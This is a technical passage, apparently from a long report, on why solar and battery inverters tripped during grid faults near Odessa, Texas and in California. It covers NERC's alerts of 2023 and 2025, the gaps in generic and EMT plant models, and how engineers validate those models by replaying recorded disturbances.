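where $V$ is the voltage in pu and $I_q$ is the reactive current as a fraction of rated current. With $K = 2$ and a voltage of 0.7 pu, an inverter injects 0.6 of its rated current as reactive current. The repair reduced $K$ from 2 to 1, which halves this to 0.3.

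A lower $K$ helps just after the fault clears, while the inverter is still injecting the current meant for the dip. Reactive current flowing through the reactance $X$ between the inverter and the rest of the grid raises the inverter's voltage by roughly $X I_q$. If $X$ is 0.5 pu, a plausible value for a plant at the end of a weak line, the voltage rises to about 1.3 pu with $K = 2$, right at the inverter's fixed trip threshold, but only to 1.15 pu with $K = 1$.

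Halving the reactive current an inverter injects during a fault halves its support for voltage, so the voltage nearby dips further. A neighbouring plant that uses momentary cessation or has tight undervoltage settings may then be more likely to drop out. However, the inverter has more of its capped current left, which it can use for active power if its settings allow. Whether the repair helps the region as a whole depends on the strength of the grid, how many plants make the change and how their neighbours respond.

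Planners could have simulated this, but the change went largely unstudied, partly because of the rules and models of the time. ERCOT had tightened its model requirements in 2020 and 2021, but only for newly connecting plants, and it had not tested many of the older plants' EMT models for quality. A study with a model that had no overvoltage trip would have shown only the drawback of lowering $K$, since the plant would have stayed connected at either setting. Owners could make the change in software, and no routine follow-up required anyone to compare the plant's performance before and after.

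### The other disturbances since 2018

By May 2025, NERC had issued ten reports on major disturbances since 2016. These disturbances involved more than 15,000 MW of unexpected losses in total, according to NERC's 2025 industry alert, *Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling*. The table lists the disturbances from these reports that occurred after the Canyon 2 fire.

| Disturbance | Loss (MW) | Main causes | Already known? |
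|---|---|---|---|
| Angeles Forest and Palmdale Roost, California, April and May 2018 | 877 and 711 | Momentary cessation, tight undervoltage settings | Yes |
| San Fernando, California, July 2020 | About 1,000 | Slow recovery, several kinds of inverter trip | Mostly |
| Odessa, Texas, May 2021 | 1,112 | PLL loss of synchronism, overvoltage, momentary cessation | Mostly |
| Odessa, Texas, June 2021 | 518 | Inverter trips, including overcurrent | Mostly |
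| Four events in southern California, June to August 2021 | 511 to 765 each | Inverter trips, momentary cessation, slow recovery | Mostly |
| Texas Panhandle, March 2022 | About 1,200 (wind) | Turbine protection and controls | Partly |
| Two battery events in California, March and April 2022 | About 900 in all | Inverter protection | Partly |
| Odessa, Texas, June 2022 | 1,711 | Overcurrent, phase jump, overvoltage | Mostly |
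| Southwest Utah, April 2023 | 921 | Inverter trips | Mostly |

Causes already on record account for about 1,450 MW of the 2022 loss at Odessa, or 85%. In their report on the 2021 fault, NERC and Texas RE had listed the kinds of trip found by then, including overcurrent, phase jump, instantaneous overvoltage and false frequency readings. Momentary cessation and slow ramps had been on record since Blue Cut. The only identified cause that was not on record was dc bus unbalance, at 198 MW. Many inverters split their dc bus into two halves with a capacitor across each, and the unbalance protection shuts the inverter down if the two voltages drift too far apart.

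The battery events matter because the technology was new to the grid and owners could in principle have bought equipment designed to avoid the problems seen in solar plants. Every battery plant involved lost part of its output when inverter protection tripped during an ordinary fault between one phase and the ground. NERC found both new causes and ones it had already reported. Most of the inverters came from companies that also make solar inverters, and NERC warned that batteries might have the same systemic problems.

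NERC and WECC repeated the Odessa report's recommendations in their report on the four California events of 2021, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Report by NERC and WECC says reduction of solar resources could cause reliability risks*. The Odessa report had already repeated much of the advice given after Blue Cut and Canyon 2.

### How much of the rise is growth

Total losses have risen over time. About 10,000 MW of the nearly 15,000 MW of losses in NERC's *Inverter Based Resource Modeling Deficiencies Aggregated Report* came from disturbances between 2020 and 2024. NERC notes that the increase coincides with the growth of the fleet, and a larger fleet would lose more power even if each plant behaved as before.

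Texas had about 7,200 MW of solar capacity at the time of the first Odessa fault, and the 1,112 MW lost was about 15% of that. By March 2022 it had 11,325 MW, according to Texas RE, and the loss in June was again about 15%. On this rough measure, growth in solar capacity explains almost all of the increase in the loss between the two faults.

This is a crude measure, because capacity is not the same as output and the loss depends on how many plants are close enough to the fault to be affected. Even so, the share should have fallen if the repairs had worked. New plants were a chance to lower it further, since it is much easier to set an inverter correctly before a plant is connected than to change it later. Of the 1,710 MW lost in 2022, 645 MW came from five plants that do not appear in ERCOT's 2021 list. Some of them may have been running in 2021 and ridden through the first fault, but newly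 built plants were evidently still affected by causes that NERC had described years earlier.

Single events have grown less than the totals. The worst fault at Blue Cut in 2016 reduced output by 1,178 MW, and the worst on record since then, at Odessa in 2022, reduced it by 1,711 MW. The higher total since 2020 therefore comes mainly from more frequent events. It may also reflect closer attention, since Texas RE and ERCOT were by then watching for such drops in solar output.

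### Why the warnings did not stop the trips

NERC had issued two alerts and published detailed guidelines before the first Odessa fault. Most of the owners there knew about the guidelines, which were voluntary, but had not followed them. An owner whose inverters tripped for a few minutes faced no penalty and lost little revenue. ERCOT had no rule on how quickly a plant had to return after a trip, so most owners left the manufacturer's five-minute timer unchanged. Some had shortened it, and their plants returned within about 30 seconds.

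The mandatory standards did not fill the gap. PRC-024 covered only protection against abnormal voltage and frequency, so an inverter could trip on phase jump, overcurrent or PLL loss of synchronism without breaching it. Auditors checked owners' documents rather than how plants had behaved in faults, so a plant could trip at a voltage where the standard did not allow it and still pass its audit. The standard on protection errors excluded trips by a plant's protection for faults elsewhere on the grid, so owners did not have to analyse or report them.

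As a result, many owners did not know anything had gone wrong until ERCOT wrote to them. Even then, they often could not find the cause. In 2021, only one plant could supply a recording from inside an inverter that had tripped. Manufacturers told NERC and Texas RE that inverters treat overvoltage and similar trips as minor faults and don't save the waveform by default, although an owner can ask for it. Without a recording, the owner has just a trip code, which identifies only the first function to act.

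A transmission company has the most influence over a plant before signing the connection agreement, but most of the tripping mechanisms do not appear in the phasor studies that planners normally carry out at that stage. The problems therefore appeared after the plants had connected, when operators had little authority to demand changes. For this reason, NERC and Texas RE wanted FERC to put detailed performance requirements into its standard connection agreements.

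*Inverter Based Resource Performance and Modeling*, from MRO, the regional reliability body for much of central North America, traces the problem to an older division of labour in which manufacturers designed generators and utility engineers designed the system around them. This worked for rotating machines, whose response was predictable, but nobody had given inverter manufacturers an adequate specification of what the system needed. Without one, it was understandable for a manufacturer to copy a trip curve from a standard or keep a function from the rooftop market.

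Another weakness of the alerts was that each concentrated on the most recent causes. That could work when the cause was a single setting that the manufacturer was willing to change, as with the false frequency trips at Blue Cut. But neither alert required owners to show that a plant would ride through an ordinary fault, whatever function might trip it.

### The alerts of 2023 and 2025

In 2023, NERC issued a Level 2 alert on the performance of solar plants and gave owners until 30 June to respond. The alert covered only plants large enough to fall under NERC's definition of the bulk electric system. NERC strongly recommended, but did not require, that owners also apply the advice to their smaller plants and send data on them.

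The replies confirmed the investigators' findings at Odessa that owners were not carrying out the voluntary recommendations and that many did not have basic information about their own equipment readily available. NERC had expected them to hold these records and to get any missing ones from the manufacturer. When it issued a separate alert on models, so few owners returned the data that it extended the deadline, which it had done only once before for an alert.

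On 20 May 2025, NERC moved up to a Level 3 alert, its highest level, which requires board approval. The alert went to transmission companies and planners as well as plant owners, and it sets out four "essential actions". Transmission companies and planners should publish the performance they expect of IBRs, including how quickly power must return after a fault. Planners should check that the models they receive represent the installed equipment. Transmission companies and planners should also review the plants already running on their systems. Owners should make sure their models and equipment match, and keep them matched when either changes.

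Several details address the failures at Odessa. The definition of ride-through covers "any other causes of tripping", and NERC gives phase-angle jumps and dc bus protection as examples, so a plant that fixed one cause of tripping but then tripped for another would still fall short. NERC wants delays or filters on measurements to prevent instantaneous trips. It also asks owners to check changes against the model before making them in the field and to tell planners about them, which would have alerted planners to the K-factor repair. It warns that a firmware update can reset control settings to the factory defaults, which could unintentionally undo a repair.

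Recipients had to reply by 18 August 2025, but NERC said they would face no penalties for not carrying out the actions. For most of the actions, NERC asked whether the organisation already complied and, if not, whether it would do so in 2025, 2026 or 2027 or had "No Plans to Update". NERC promised to send FERC an anonymised summary of the answers. Any enforceable requirements had to come from the reliability standards that FERC had ordered.

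## What the Odessa plants' models left out

Even with accurate settings, the models would not have let planners foresee the losses at Odessa. NERC and Texas RE's report on the 2022 fault reviewed the models of 14 affected plants. Thirteen had standard library models for phasor studies, and all 14 had EMT models, but none of these models reproduced its plant's response. The library models could not trip for most of the reasons that the real plants did. EMT simulation can represent those reasons, but the people who built the models had left out many of the protective functions.

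### The standard library model, block by block

WECC's *Generic Solar Photovoltaic System Dynamic Simulation Model Specification* (2012) represents a solar plant as a chain of three blocks, and today's library keeps that structure. A plant control block sends targets to an electrical control block, which turns them into current commands. A generator/converter block then turns those commands into current flowing into the simulated grid. WECC's *Inverter-Based Resources Power Plant Modeling and Validation Guideline* describes today's versions and recommends time steps of 1 to 10 milliseconds.

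The optional plant control block represents the slow controller at the substation. It compares the voltage and power there with their targets and corrects the commands to the inverters. It can also reduce or raise power when the grid's frequency drifts. During a deep voltage dip it freezes, as a real plant controller normally does, so it affects how the plant recovers more than how it behaves during the fault.

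The electrical control block represents the controls of a single inverter. It divides the power target by the voltage to get the active current command, and adds reactive current when the voltage is low. It then caps the total:

$I_p = \dfrac{P_{ref}}{V}, \qquad \sqrt{I_p^2 + I_q^2} \le I_{max}$

Here $I_p$ is the active current, $I_q$ the reactive current and $P_{ref}$ the power target. If the total current exceeds the cap, a switch sets which current takes priority, and the other is limited to the remaining capacity.

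Suppose a plant near Odessa, modelled with these rules, is at full output when its voltage falls to 0.7 pu, close to the lowest value on the 345 kV network in both faults. With a K-factor of 2, reactive current takes 0.6 of the rated current. Meeting the power target would take an active current of 1/0.7, or 1.43 pu, but the cap leaves only $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$. Output falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 pu for the three cycles of the fault, then climbs back at the ramp rate the modeller entered. Different parameters would change the depth of the dip and the speed of the recovery, but none would keep the plant offline for five minutes, because nothing in the block can trip the plant.

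The generator/converter block omits the most physics. A real inverter's current can surge briefly before its fast control loops correct it. The oldest and simplest version of the block leaves out these loops and injects the commanded current after a short lag (20 milliseconds in WECC's example). WECC's *Value and Limitations of the Positive Sequence Generic Models* (2015), written by a group of the models' developers, lists the inner current loops and most of the PLL's behaviour among the omissions.

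This version cannot reproduce two causes of the power loss at Odessa. The current follows a command that the previous block has already capped, so it cannot surge past the limit and cause an overcurrent trip. It also automatically stays in step with the simulated grid voltage, so the plant cannot lose synchronism. WECC has since approved a second version, which behaves better on weak grids, where a plant is large compared with the short-circuit power available at its connection. A third version includes a generic PLL and inner current loops. Most simulation programs offer it, but WECC has not approved it for use in the western grid.

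None of the blocks contains inverter or plant protection. WECC's specification for the library allowed this, since it required either built-in trip functions or a way to connect external ones. A planner can attach a standard relay model that disconnects the plant when voltage or frequency stays outside a limit for a set time. WECC recommends using this relay to represent the minimum disturbance the plant must tolerate. If the real inverters have tighter settings than that minimum requires, the simulated plant will stay connected when the real one trips. For frequency, WECC advises running the relay in a monitoring mode that never trips the plant, because phasor programs calculate frequency poorly during and just after a nearby fault. This prevents false trips in the simulation, but it also means the simulation can't reproduce the false frequency trips that happened in the field.

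The model also replaces the plant's hundreds of inverters with one equivalent inverter on one equivalent feeder. At Odessa, as in California, some inverters in a plant tripped while others rode through, but a single equivalent inverter must either trip or ride through. WECC suggests a separate equivalent for each group of inverters that share settings. This helps when settings differ, but not when voltage varies between identical inverters along a feeder.

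### What the balanced voltage conceals

A phasor program that keeps only the balanced part of the voltage feeds all of these blocks a single number, the positive-sequence voltage. For the three phase voltages $V_a$, $V_b$ and $V_c$, it is

$V_1 = \dfrac{1}{3}\left(V_a + aV_b + a^2V_c\right)$

where multiplying by $a$ rotates a phasor by 120 degrees. On a healthy grid, the three voltages are equal and 120 degrees apart. The rotations line them up, and $V_1$ is 1.0 pu.

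For a fault that takes phase A to zero and leaves the other two phases normal, the formula gives (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67 pu, as in the earlier example. Transformers between the line and the inverters usually spread the dip, so that an inverter measures about 0.58 pu on two phases and 1.0 pu on the third, while the positive-sequence voltage remains 0.67 pu. An inverter that trips when any phase falls below 0.6 pu would shut down, but a model that applies the same threshold to the positive-sequence voltage would show it riding through the fault.

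Positive-sequence models miss overvoltage in the same way. If one of the healthy phases rises to 1.3 pu, the positive-sequence voltage is (0 + 1.3 + 1)/3 = 0.77 pu. That phase has reached the fixed limit that tripped inverters at Odessa, but the model still shows a voltage dip.

A model that uses only the positive-sequence voltage angle can also miss most of the angle change that an inverter measures on individual phases. In the ideal case, a short circuit between two phases makes their voltage angles jump by 60 degrees in opposite directions. The positive-sequence voltage falls to 0.5 pu, but its angle does not change because the two jumps cancel. The worst faults at Blue Cut and both Canyon 2 faults were of this type. In real networks, the positive-sequence angle does shift somewhat during such a fault, and it also moves when the breakers open the line.

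The developers of the library models also warned in 2015 that the models tend to produce a false voltage spike, lasting about a cycle, when a fault clears. They advised users to ignore it in most cases, because the fast controls of real converters keep such spikes far smaller. Real plants have since tripped on voltage spikes that occurred as a fault cleared. The simulated spike comes from the time step and the way the model connects to the network equations, so it cannot be used to predict the real ones. But engineers who have learned to dismiss spikes at fault clearing may be more likely to overlook the problem.

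### Which trips a simulation can represent

NERC and Texas RE's report on the 2021 fault included a table comparing how well phasor and EMT models could represent each cause of tripping. In that table, the phasor models available to planners could not capture many of the causes. Ramasubramanian, Baker and colleagues (2022) replied from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, in *Differentiating between Applicability of Simulation Domains and Inverter Mathematical Models*. They accepted this as a description of the models in use, but objected to treating the limits of those models as limits of phasor simulation itself. The table below gives their assessment of what each method could do with accurate, validated models, and what the submitted models typically lacked.

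| Cause of trip | Phasor simulation | EMT simulation | What submitted models typically lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous overcurrent | No | Yes | Trip function, detailed feeders |
| Instantaneous overvoltage, at inverter or feeder | No | Yes | Trip function, detailed feeders |
| False frequency reading | Yes | Yes | PLL in phasor models, trip function in both |
| PLL loss of synchronism | Yes | Yes | PLL in phasor models, trip function in both |
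| Phase jump | Yes | Yes | Trip function |
| Reverse dc current or low dc voltage | Yes | Yes | Dc side of the inverter |
| Underfrequency relay on a feeder | Yes | Yes | Relay model |

Overcurrent and instantaneous overvoltage develop within a fraction of a cycle, so a phasor program cannot represent them. EMT simulation can, but many of the EMT models that planners received had no trip function for either. Adding the function may not be enough, because the inductance and capacitance of the plant's feeders shape these peaks. Ramasubramanian and colleagues conclude that a model may need to represent the feeders in detail. Planners' EMT models generally combine the feeders into an equivalent circuit to save computing time, according to *Modeling Inverter-Based Resources* from the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), a set of answers that the NERC engineer Ryan Quint gave after an ESIG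 webinar in December 2022.

To model trips that depend on the PLL, the EPRI researchers cite newer phasor models that include a PLL and run at steps of 1 millisecond instead of the usual quarter of a cycle. In their test, a fault lowered the voltage at a solar plant to about 0.6 pu. The plant recovered when the grid remained fairly strong after the fault, but when the fault left the grid very weak, the PLL lost synchronism and its frequency estimate went wrong. Both the phasor model and an EMT model showed this failure. Ramasubramanian also led the work on this type of phasor model, so the test is more a demonstration by its developers than an independent check.

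The test also differs from what happened at Odessa. The inverters there tripped on an angle shift of about ten degrees, which a PLL can normally follow, and not because the grid was too weak. Quint considers phase jumps of 40 degrees or more normal on the transmission system. To predict the trip, a model needs the threshold and exactly how the inverter measures the angle. The EPRI paper acknowledges that if a problem comes from how an inverter processes its measurements, neither kind of simulation will predict it unless the model includes that processing. The false 57 Hz readings at Blue Cut were such a problem, because they depended on the length of the measurement window.

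The table's yes for phase jump also needs qualifying, because it is firm only for the balanced part of the shift, such as the change that remains after the faulted line has opened. A phasor program calculates the voltage angle at every point in the network, so comparing its change with a threshold is easy. But as the example of two shorted phases shows, the positive-sequence angle may hardly move while the individual phases jump.

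Almost all phasor models leave out the dc side of the plant, and some EMT models replace the dc bus with an ideal source. An ideal source holds its voltage whatever happens, so neither low dc voltage nor reverse current can occur in the model. EPRI researchers argue that even a phasor model could include the dc capacitor and the panels behind it. Their table does not cover dc voltage unbalance, which tripped two plants in 2022. Modelling unbalance would need more detail, because it is a difference between the voltages of the two halves of the dc bus, and a model with a single capacitor represents only the total. The currents that charge the halves vary within each cycle, so EMT simulation is the natural method. NERC and Texas RE found that manufacturers had left dc-side protection out of their models because nobody had required it.

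Feeder relays are simple devices with known thresholds. An underfrequency relay can be added to either a phasor or an EMT model, but the phasor version is approximate and relies on a frequency calculation that WECC considers unreliable close to a fault. An instantaneous overvoltage relay, like those that disconnected every feeder of one Odessa plant in 2021, requires an EMT model.

A wrong ride-through configuration is the easiest case to represent, because both kinds of model include the controls and the modeller can enter the values installed at the plant. But the modeller must also choose the right mode. According to WECC, the library blocks can be combined into more than 30 modes of operation, and the right parameter values in the wrong mode still give the wrong response. *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability* reports that most of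 the phasor models of solar plants in region-wide studies did not have accurate parameters for large disturbances. Ordinary staged tests are too mild to expose these errors.

In ERCOT's early figures for 2022, overcurrent and overvoltage, which phasor simulation cannot represent, accounted for 740 MW, or 43%, of the solar loss. Phase jump, dc unbalance and overfrequency accounted for another 633 MW, or 37%, and the plants' models lacked the functions needed to represent them. Momentary cessation and slow ramps, which a library model can approximate with the right parameters, accounted for 278 MW, or 16%. The causes of the rest were unknown. Even a perfect set of parameters for the 13 library models would therefore have explained only about a sixth of the loss. EMT simulation could represent nearly every cause, but having EMT models did little to help planners because the models they had received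 lacked the functions that tripped the plants.

### The dispute over generic models

The case for library models is based on the problems planners in the western grid had in the early 2000s, when they relied on models that manufacturers had written for their own wind turbines and solar inverters. Non-disclosure agreements often prevented utilities from sharing these models. Utilities also use different simulation programs, and a model written for one might not run in another. A model of a plant in a distant region could stop a whole study from starting, and the engineer running the study had no documentation to help find the fault. WECC's 2015 paper adds that models from different suppliers sometimes interfered with each other because they used the same variable names. Library models are generic, so planners can also use them to study plants that have not been built and whose equipment nobody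 has chosen.

WECC has always set limits on the use of its simplified models. It designed the library for slow oscillations, roughly 0.1 to 10 Hz, and mainly for balanced faults. It says utilities may need manufacturer-specific models to study a local area, though those models also have the basic limits of phasor simulation if they run in a phasor program. WECC does not recommend the simplified models for judging whether a plant will ride through a fault.

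Quint took a much harder line in December 2022, writing in his answers for ESIG that "I strongly discourage generic models across the board." He made exceptions for old plants and for exploratory studies of the distant future. He also rejected tuning a generic model to recorded data, because he thought a model should come from the equipment and settings in the field. One of his examples was a type of wind turbine whose manufacturer designed its power to drop to zero after a fault. He called this very common and said that few planners knew of it because their phasor models didn't show it. Yet he did not think that engineers could model every protective function, and he hoped that including certain ones would expose most harmful settings. The masked trips at Odessa show why it is difficult to choose which functions to include, since the next one to act may be one that the modeller considered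 unimportant.

NERC takes a more moderate formal position in its 2024 Level 2 alert, *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, where it accepts standard library models for building the shared model of a whole interconnection. For studies of a local area or a new plant's connection, NERC wants equipment-specific models, and planners should generally not use a library model unless the manufacturer has verified it. NERC also warns that the default parameters in software manuals are only for getting a simulation started and do not describe any actual plant. If a manufacturer has gone out of business, NERC accepts a carefully fitted library model as a substitute, which matters for the owners in Texas whose supplier stopped making large inverters.

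This leaves the library models in the studies where WECC most wanted them, so the two positions are closer than Quint's remark suggests. They still differ on whether a region-wide study can leave out ride-through. WECC calls the limitation acceptable because such studies focus on how the system recovers, not on conditions during the fault. That reasoning holds if the plants are still connected when the recovery begins. In June 2022, 1,711 MW of solar output was missing after a three-cycle fault, and a study that assumed those plants had ridden through would have started its recovery with too much generation.

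Distance also weakens NERC's division. Some of the plants that lost output in 2021 were 200 miles from the fault, so a planner who used detailed models near Odessa and library models elsewhere would have missed them. Replacing every library model with an EMT model would not be simple. Ramasubramanian and colleagues at EPRI point out that the computing load usually forces engineers to cut the network down to a small area for EMT studies, and they may not simulate faults many substations away. The EPRI team therefore doubts that more detailed models alone would have given planners enough insight into trips caused by remote faults.

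NERC's alert asks planners to collect a library model of each plant, an equipment-specific phasor model and, if they carry out EMT studies, an EMT model. It also asks the plant's owner for a report comparing these models with one another and with the actual product. If the EMT model trips on a ten-degree phase jump and the library model does not, the report should show the difference. A planner could then add a trip function to the library model for the region-wide study. This works only if the EMT model includes the trip, and the EMT models of many Odessa plants did not.

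## Replaying recorded disturbances through plant models

Engineers can look for missing functions and wrong settings by comparing a model with a recording of a real disturbance. For a single plant, they usually use playback, in which they feed the recorded voltage and frequency into the plant's model and compare its power output with the plant's. Engineers adopted the practice largely because of a 1996 blackout in western North America.

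### The outage of 10 August 1996

*Model Validation for the August 10,1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes the blackout of 10 August 1996. That afternoon, the Pacific Northwest was exporting large amounts of power to California over a group of ac lines and one long dc line. A 500 kV line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and shorted. Its power moved to other lines, and voltages along the lower Columbia River fell. Five minutes later, thirteen generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to trip one after another because their protection malfunctioned. Power started to swing between north and south about once every four seconds. The swings grew until the ac lines to California disconnected, and the western grid broke into four islands. About 7.5 million customers lost power.

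The three engineers worked at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), the federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's transmission grid. They entered the power flows from just before the outage and the sequence of events into a simulation of the whole western grid, using the dynamic models that planners shared at the time. In the simulation, the swings died away, the voltage did not decay, the dc line held its power constant, and frequency dipped only 60% as far as in the recordings. A planner who had simulated this exact sequence beforehand would have concluded that the grid could survive it.

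Kosterev and colleagues then changed the models until the simulation resembled the recordings. They wrote a detailed model of the dc line and its controls, and added the voltage controls of plants on the lower Columbia and the automatic signals that raise certain plants' output after a loss. They removed the speed controls of large steam turbines, which in practice may take minutes to respond. The simulated swings still died away too fast, so the team replaced the simple model of customer demand with one that included electric motors.

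The table compares the recorded swings with those in the revised simulation. Negative damping means the swings grow. At −7.62%, each swing is about 60% larger than the one before.

| Stage | Recorded | Simulated with revised models |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 Hz, 0% damping | 0.247 Hz, 0% damping |
| After other plants raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

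This is a close match, but the journal printed a reply from three engineers at Powertech Labs, who had reproduced the growing swings with different changes. They mainly increased the share of demand that draws constant power whatever the voltage, which lowered the damping from 8.1% to about −3%. They could stop the simulated swings by adjusting stabilisers at three plants in southern California, whereas the BPA engineers attributed the outage to a badly stressed grid and found that extra capacitors in the Northwest would have prevented it.

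The BPA engineers answered that the Powertech changes lacked a physical basis. It was a hot Saturday, so motors in air conditioners and irrigation pumps probably made up much of the demand. The engineers had the better argument on this point, but it relied on knowledge of the weather and the equipment, because the recording alone was not enough to determine which model was right.

In a second reply, John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wrote that a working group had reported almost all of these modelling problems some years earlier. The BPA engineers agreed that the group's recommendations had been approved but never put into practice.

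After the outage, the western utilities began testing power plants. According to CIGRE US National Committee's *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), plants had to repeat the tests every five years, and the results went directly into model validation. The utilities also cut a transfer limit by 150 MW for summer 1997 because the dc line's model was inadequate. In 1999, BPA began monitoring plants during disturbances, which produced the recordings needed for playback.

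### Playback step by step

A recorder at the point of interconnection measures voltage, frequency, active power and reactive power during a disturbance. Many plants use a phasor measurement unit (PMU), which reports the size and angle of the voltage and current many times a second, with a precise time stamp. The North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI) recommends these recordings for validation because they have fine time resolution and a known location.

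The engineer then takes the plant's model out of the regional simulation and connects it to an ideal voltage source, which stands in for the rest of the grid. The source follows the recorded voltage $V(t)$. If the recorder saved frequency $f(t)$ instead of the angle, the engineer can calculate the angle from it:

$\theta(t) = \theta_0 + 2\pi \int_0^t \left(f(\tau) - f_0\right) d\tau$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting angle and $f_0$ is the nominal frequency. The engineer first sets the model to the plant's output just before the disturbance. The program then calculates the current the model would inject, and from it the active power $\hat{P}$ and reactive power $\hat{Q}$.

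Engineers usually begin by looking at the simulated and recorded curves together. For a number, they can use the root-mean-square error over $N$ samples:

$E_P = \sqrt{\dfrac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left(P_k - \hat{P}_k\right)^2}$

where $P_k$ is the recorded power at sample $k$. The same formula gives an error for reactive power.

Suppose a fault pulls the voltage of a 100 MW solar plant down to 0.7 pu while the plant is at full output. The recorder shows 100 MW before the fault, 55 MW during it, and 75, 95 and 100 MW one, two and three seconds afterwards. The submitted model has a recovery rate of 100% of output per second and gives 100, 56, 100, 100 and 100 MW. The differences are 0, 1, 25, 5 and 0 MW, so the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{651/5}$, or 11.4 MW. With a recovery rate of 20% per second, the model gives 100, 56, 76, 96 and 100 MW, and the error falls to 0.8 MW.

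The calculated error depends on which samples the engineer includes. Adding 95 samples from ordinary operation, where the model and plant agree exactly, reduces the first model's error from 11.4 to 2.6 MW without improving the model. An acceptance limit therefore means little without a stated time window, and it helps to calculate separate errors for the fault and the recovery.

The last step is to find out why the curves differ. In the example, the engineer should ask the owner for the recovery rate installed at the plant. An engineer can also let an algorithm search for it. Huang, Yang and Kosterev (2008) used an extended Kalman filter, which corrects the parameters as it works through the recording:

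$p_k = p_{k-1} + G_k\left(z_k - \hat{z}_k\right)$

Here $p_k$ is the parameter estimate after sample $k$, $z_k$ is the measurement, $\hat{z}_k$ is the model's prediction of it, and the gain $G_k$ determines how far the parameters move. The gain is larger when the parameters are uncertain and smaller when the measurements are noisy. Calibrating this way saves time, but it can produce a wrong parameter value that compensates for an error elsewhere in the model, which is why Quint objects to tuning generic models.

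A good model can still match a recording poorly. Clouds may have changed the plant's output during the recording, some inverters may have been offline, or the recorder may have had the wrong scaling. The engineer has to rule these out before concluding that the model is wrong.

### ERCOT's playback for the Odessa plants

According to *Model Validation based on Events* (Cheng, 2024), stability limits can hold the power on some Texas lines below what the lines could physically carry, and ERCOT derives most of those limits from offline phasor studies. If the plant models in those studies are too optimistic, the limits may be too high.

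ERCOT played recorded disturbance data into phasor models of affected plants near Odessa. None of the models it tested showed a notable reduction in power, although the real plants had together lost hundreds of megawatts. The disturbance was severe enough for the test to expose the problem, and the result is consistent with the omissions in the library models.

Tuning could have hidden this failure. If a plant tripped and stayed off for five minutes, an engineer could make a library model roughly match its output by lowering the model's recovery rate to about 0.3% of output per second. But the model would then recover just as slowly after every deep voltage dip, including those that the real plant rides through.

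NERC's review recorded the EMT models' ability to reproduce the event as unknown, so Shattuck's claim that they failed too overstates what NERC found. Nobody had shown that any of the 14 EMT models reproduced its plant's response, or that all 14 could not.

Many of the models probably would have failed because they lacked protective functions, and planners had no grounds for relying on them in any case. But the 2022 fault did not test EMT simulation as a method, so it is not evidence against a complete EMT model.

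Playback is also harder with EMT models because PMU recordings, though detailed enough for phasor models, are too coarse for them. At ERCOT, EMT models run in steps of 5 to 50 microseconds, according to Cheng. A PMU calculates each value from a stretch of the waveform, typically a cycle or more, so a 1.3-millisecond voltage spike like the one in the Canyon 2 fire disturbance largely disappears. Testing an overvoltage trip needs a recording of the waveform on each phase.

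### What a good match leaves untested

Most disturbances are too small to reach a trip threshold. Suppose a plant's undervoltage protection would trip it at 0.8 pu, and the plant rides through a dip to 0.85 pu. Three models, one with a threshold of 0.8 pu, one with a threshold of 0.5 pu and one with no undervoltage trip, would all give the same output and match the recording. Ten more recordings of dips to the same depth would show only that the plant does not trip at 0.85 pu for dips of that length.

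Two sets of parameters can also match the same recording and then disagree about the next fault. The K-factor, which sets how much reactive current an inverter injects during a dip, provides an example. Many inverters ignore a small band $d$ around normal voltage, so the rule becomes

$I_q = K(1 - d - V)$

Suppose the voltage falls to 0.8 pu and the plant injects 0.2 pu of reactive current. A model with $K = 1$ and no deadband reproduces this (1 × 0.2 = 0.2), and so does a model with $K = 2$ and a deadband of 0.1 pu (2 × 0.1 = 0.2). In a dip to 0.6 pu, however, the first model gives 0.4 pu of reactive current and the second gives 0.6 pu. A recording of a deeper dip would distinguish the two models, but if the plant never has one, the engineer has to look up the settings.

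Kosterev (2013) drew a similar lesson from years of work modelling customer demand. Engineers can tune these models to reproduce and explain past events, he argued, but the models can predict future behaviour only in principle, not in detail. He expected models of power plants to be more accurate. That is reasonable for a synchronous generator, which an engineer can test and whose physics limits the possible responses. Inverters seem to fall in between, because their settings are knowable but their protective functions can remain inactive for years. Kosterev also warned that positive-sequence data were no longer sufficient for modelling demand, partly because equipment responds to the exact point on the waveform at which a fault occurs. The same applies to several of the inverter trips.

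The imposed voltage creates another blind spot. On a real grid, a plant's current changes the voltage at its own connection, and its controls respond to the changed voltage. For small changes around an operating point, let $Y$ describe how much the plant's current changes with its voltage, and $Z$ how much the grid's voltage changes with the plant's current. If something elsewhere on the grid would change the voltage by $\Delta V_g$ with the plant's current held fixed, the actual change is

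$\Delta V = \Delta V_g + ZY\,\Delta V, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta V = \dfrac{\Delta V_g}{1 - ZY}$

Both $Z$ and $Y$ vary with frequency. If $ZY$ is close to 1 at some frequency, a small disturbance there produces a large oscillation. Playback fixes the voltage, which is equivalent to setting $Z$ to zero, so the oscillation cannot develop in the simulation even if it would on the real grid. Playback can therefore test $Y$ at the frequencies present in the recording, but it cannot show whether the plant will be stable on a weak grid.

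Playback can also make errors look smaller than they are, because it feeds the model the recorded voltage throughout. If a model's reactive current is wrong by 0.2 pu and the grid's reactance is 0.5 pu, the voltage at the plant would be wrong by about 0.1 pu in a full simulation, which may be enough to trip the plant or a neighbouring one.

Engineers can avoid this by simulating the whole region, as BPA did for 1996. But then a mismatch could come from any of hundreds of models, and errors in different places may cancel out. The two methods complement each other, since playback helps locate a faulty plant model and a regional simulation includes the interactions.

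### Missing and overwritten recordings

Playback also needs a good enough recording, which many plants lack. Control-room systems typically take a reading from a plant every few seconds. With a reading every four seconds, as at Blue Cut, a 50-millisecond fault has about a 1 in 80 chance of coinciding with one. Such data can show that a plant lost power and roughly when the power returned, but not what voltage its inverters measured.

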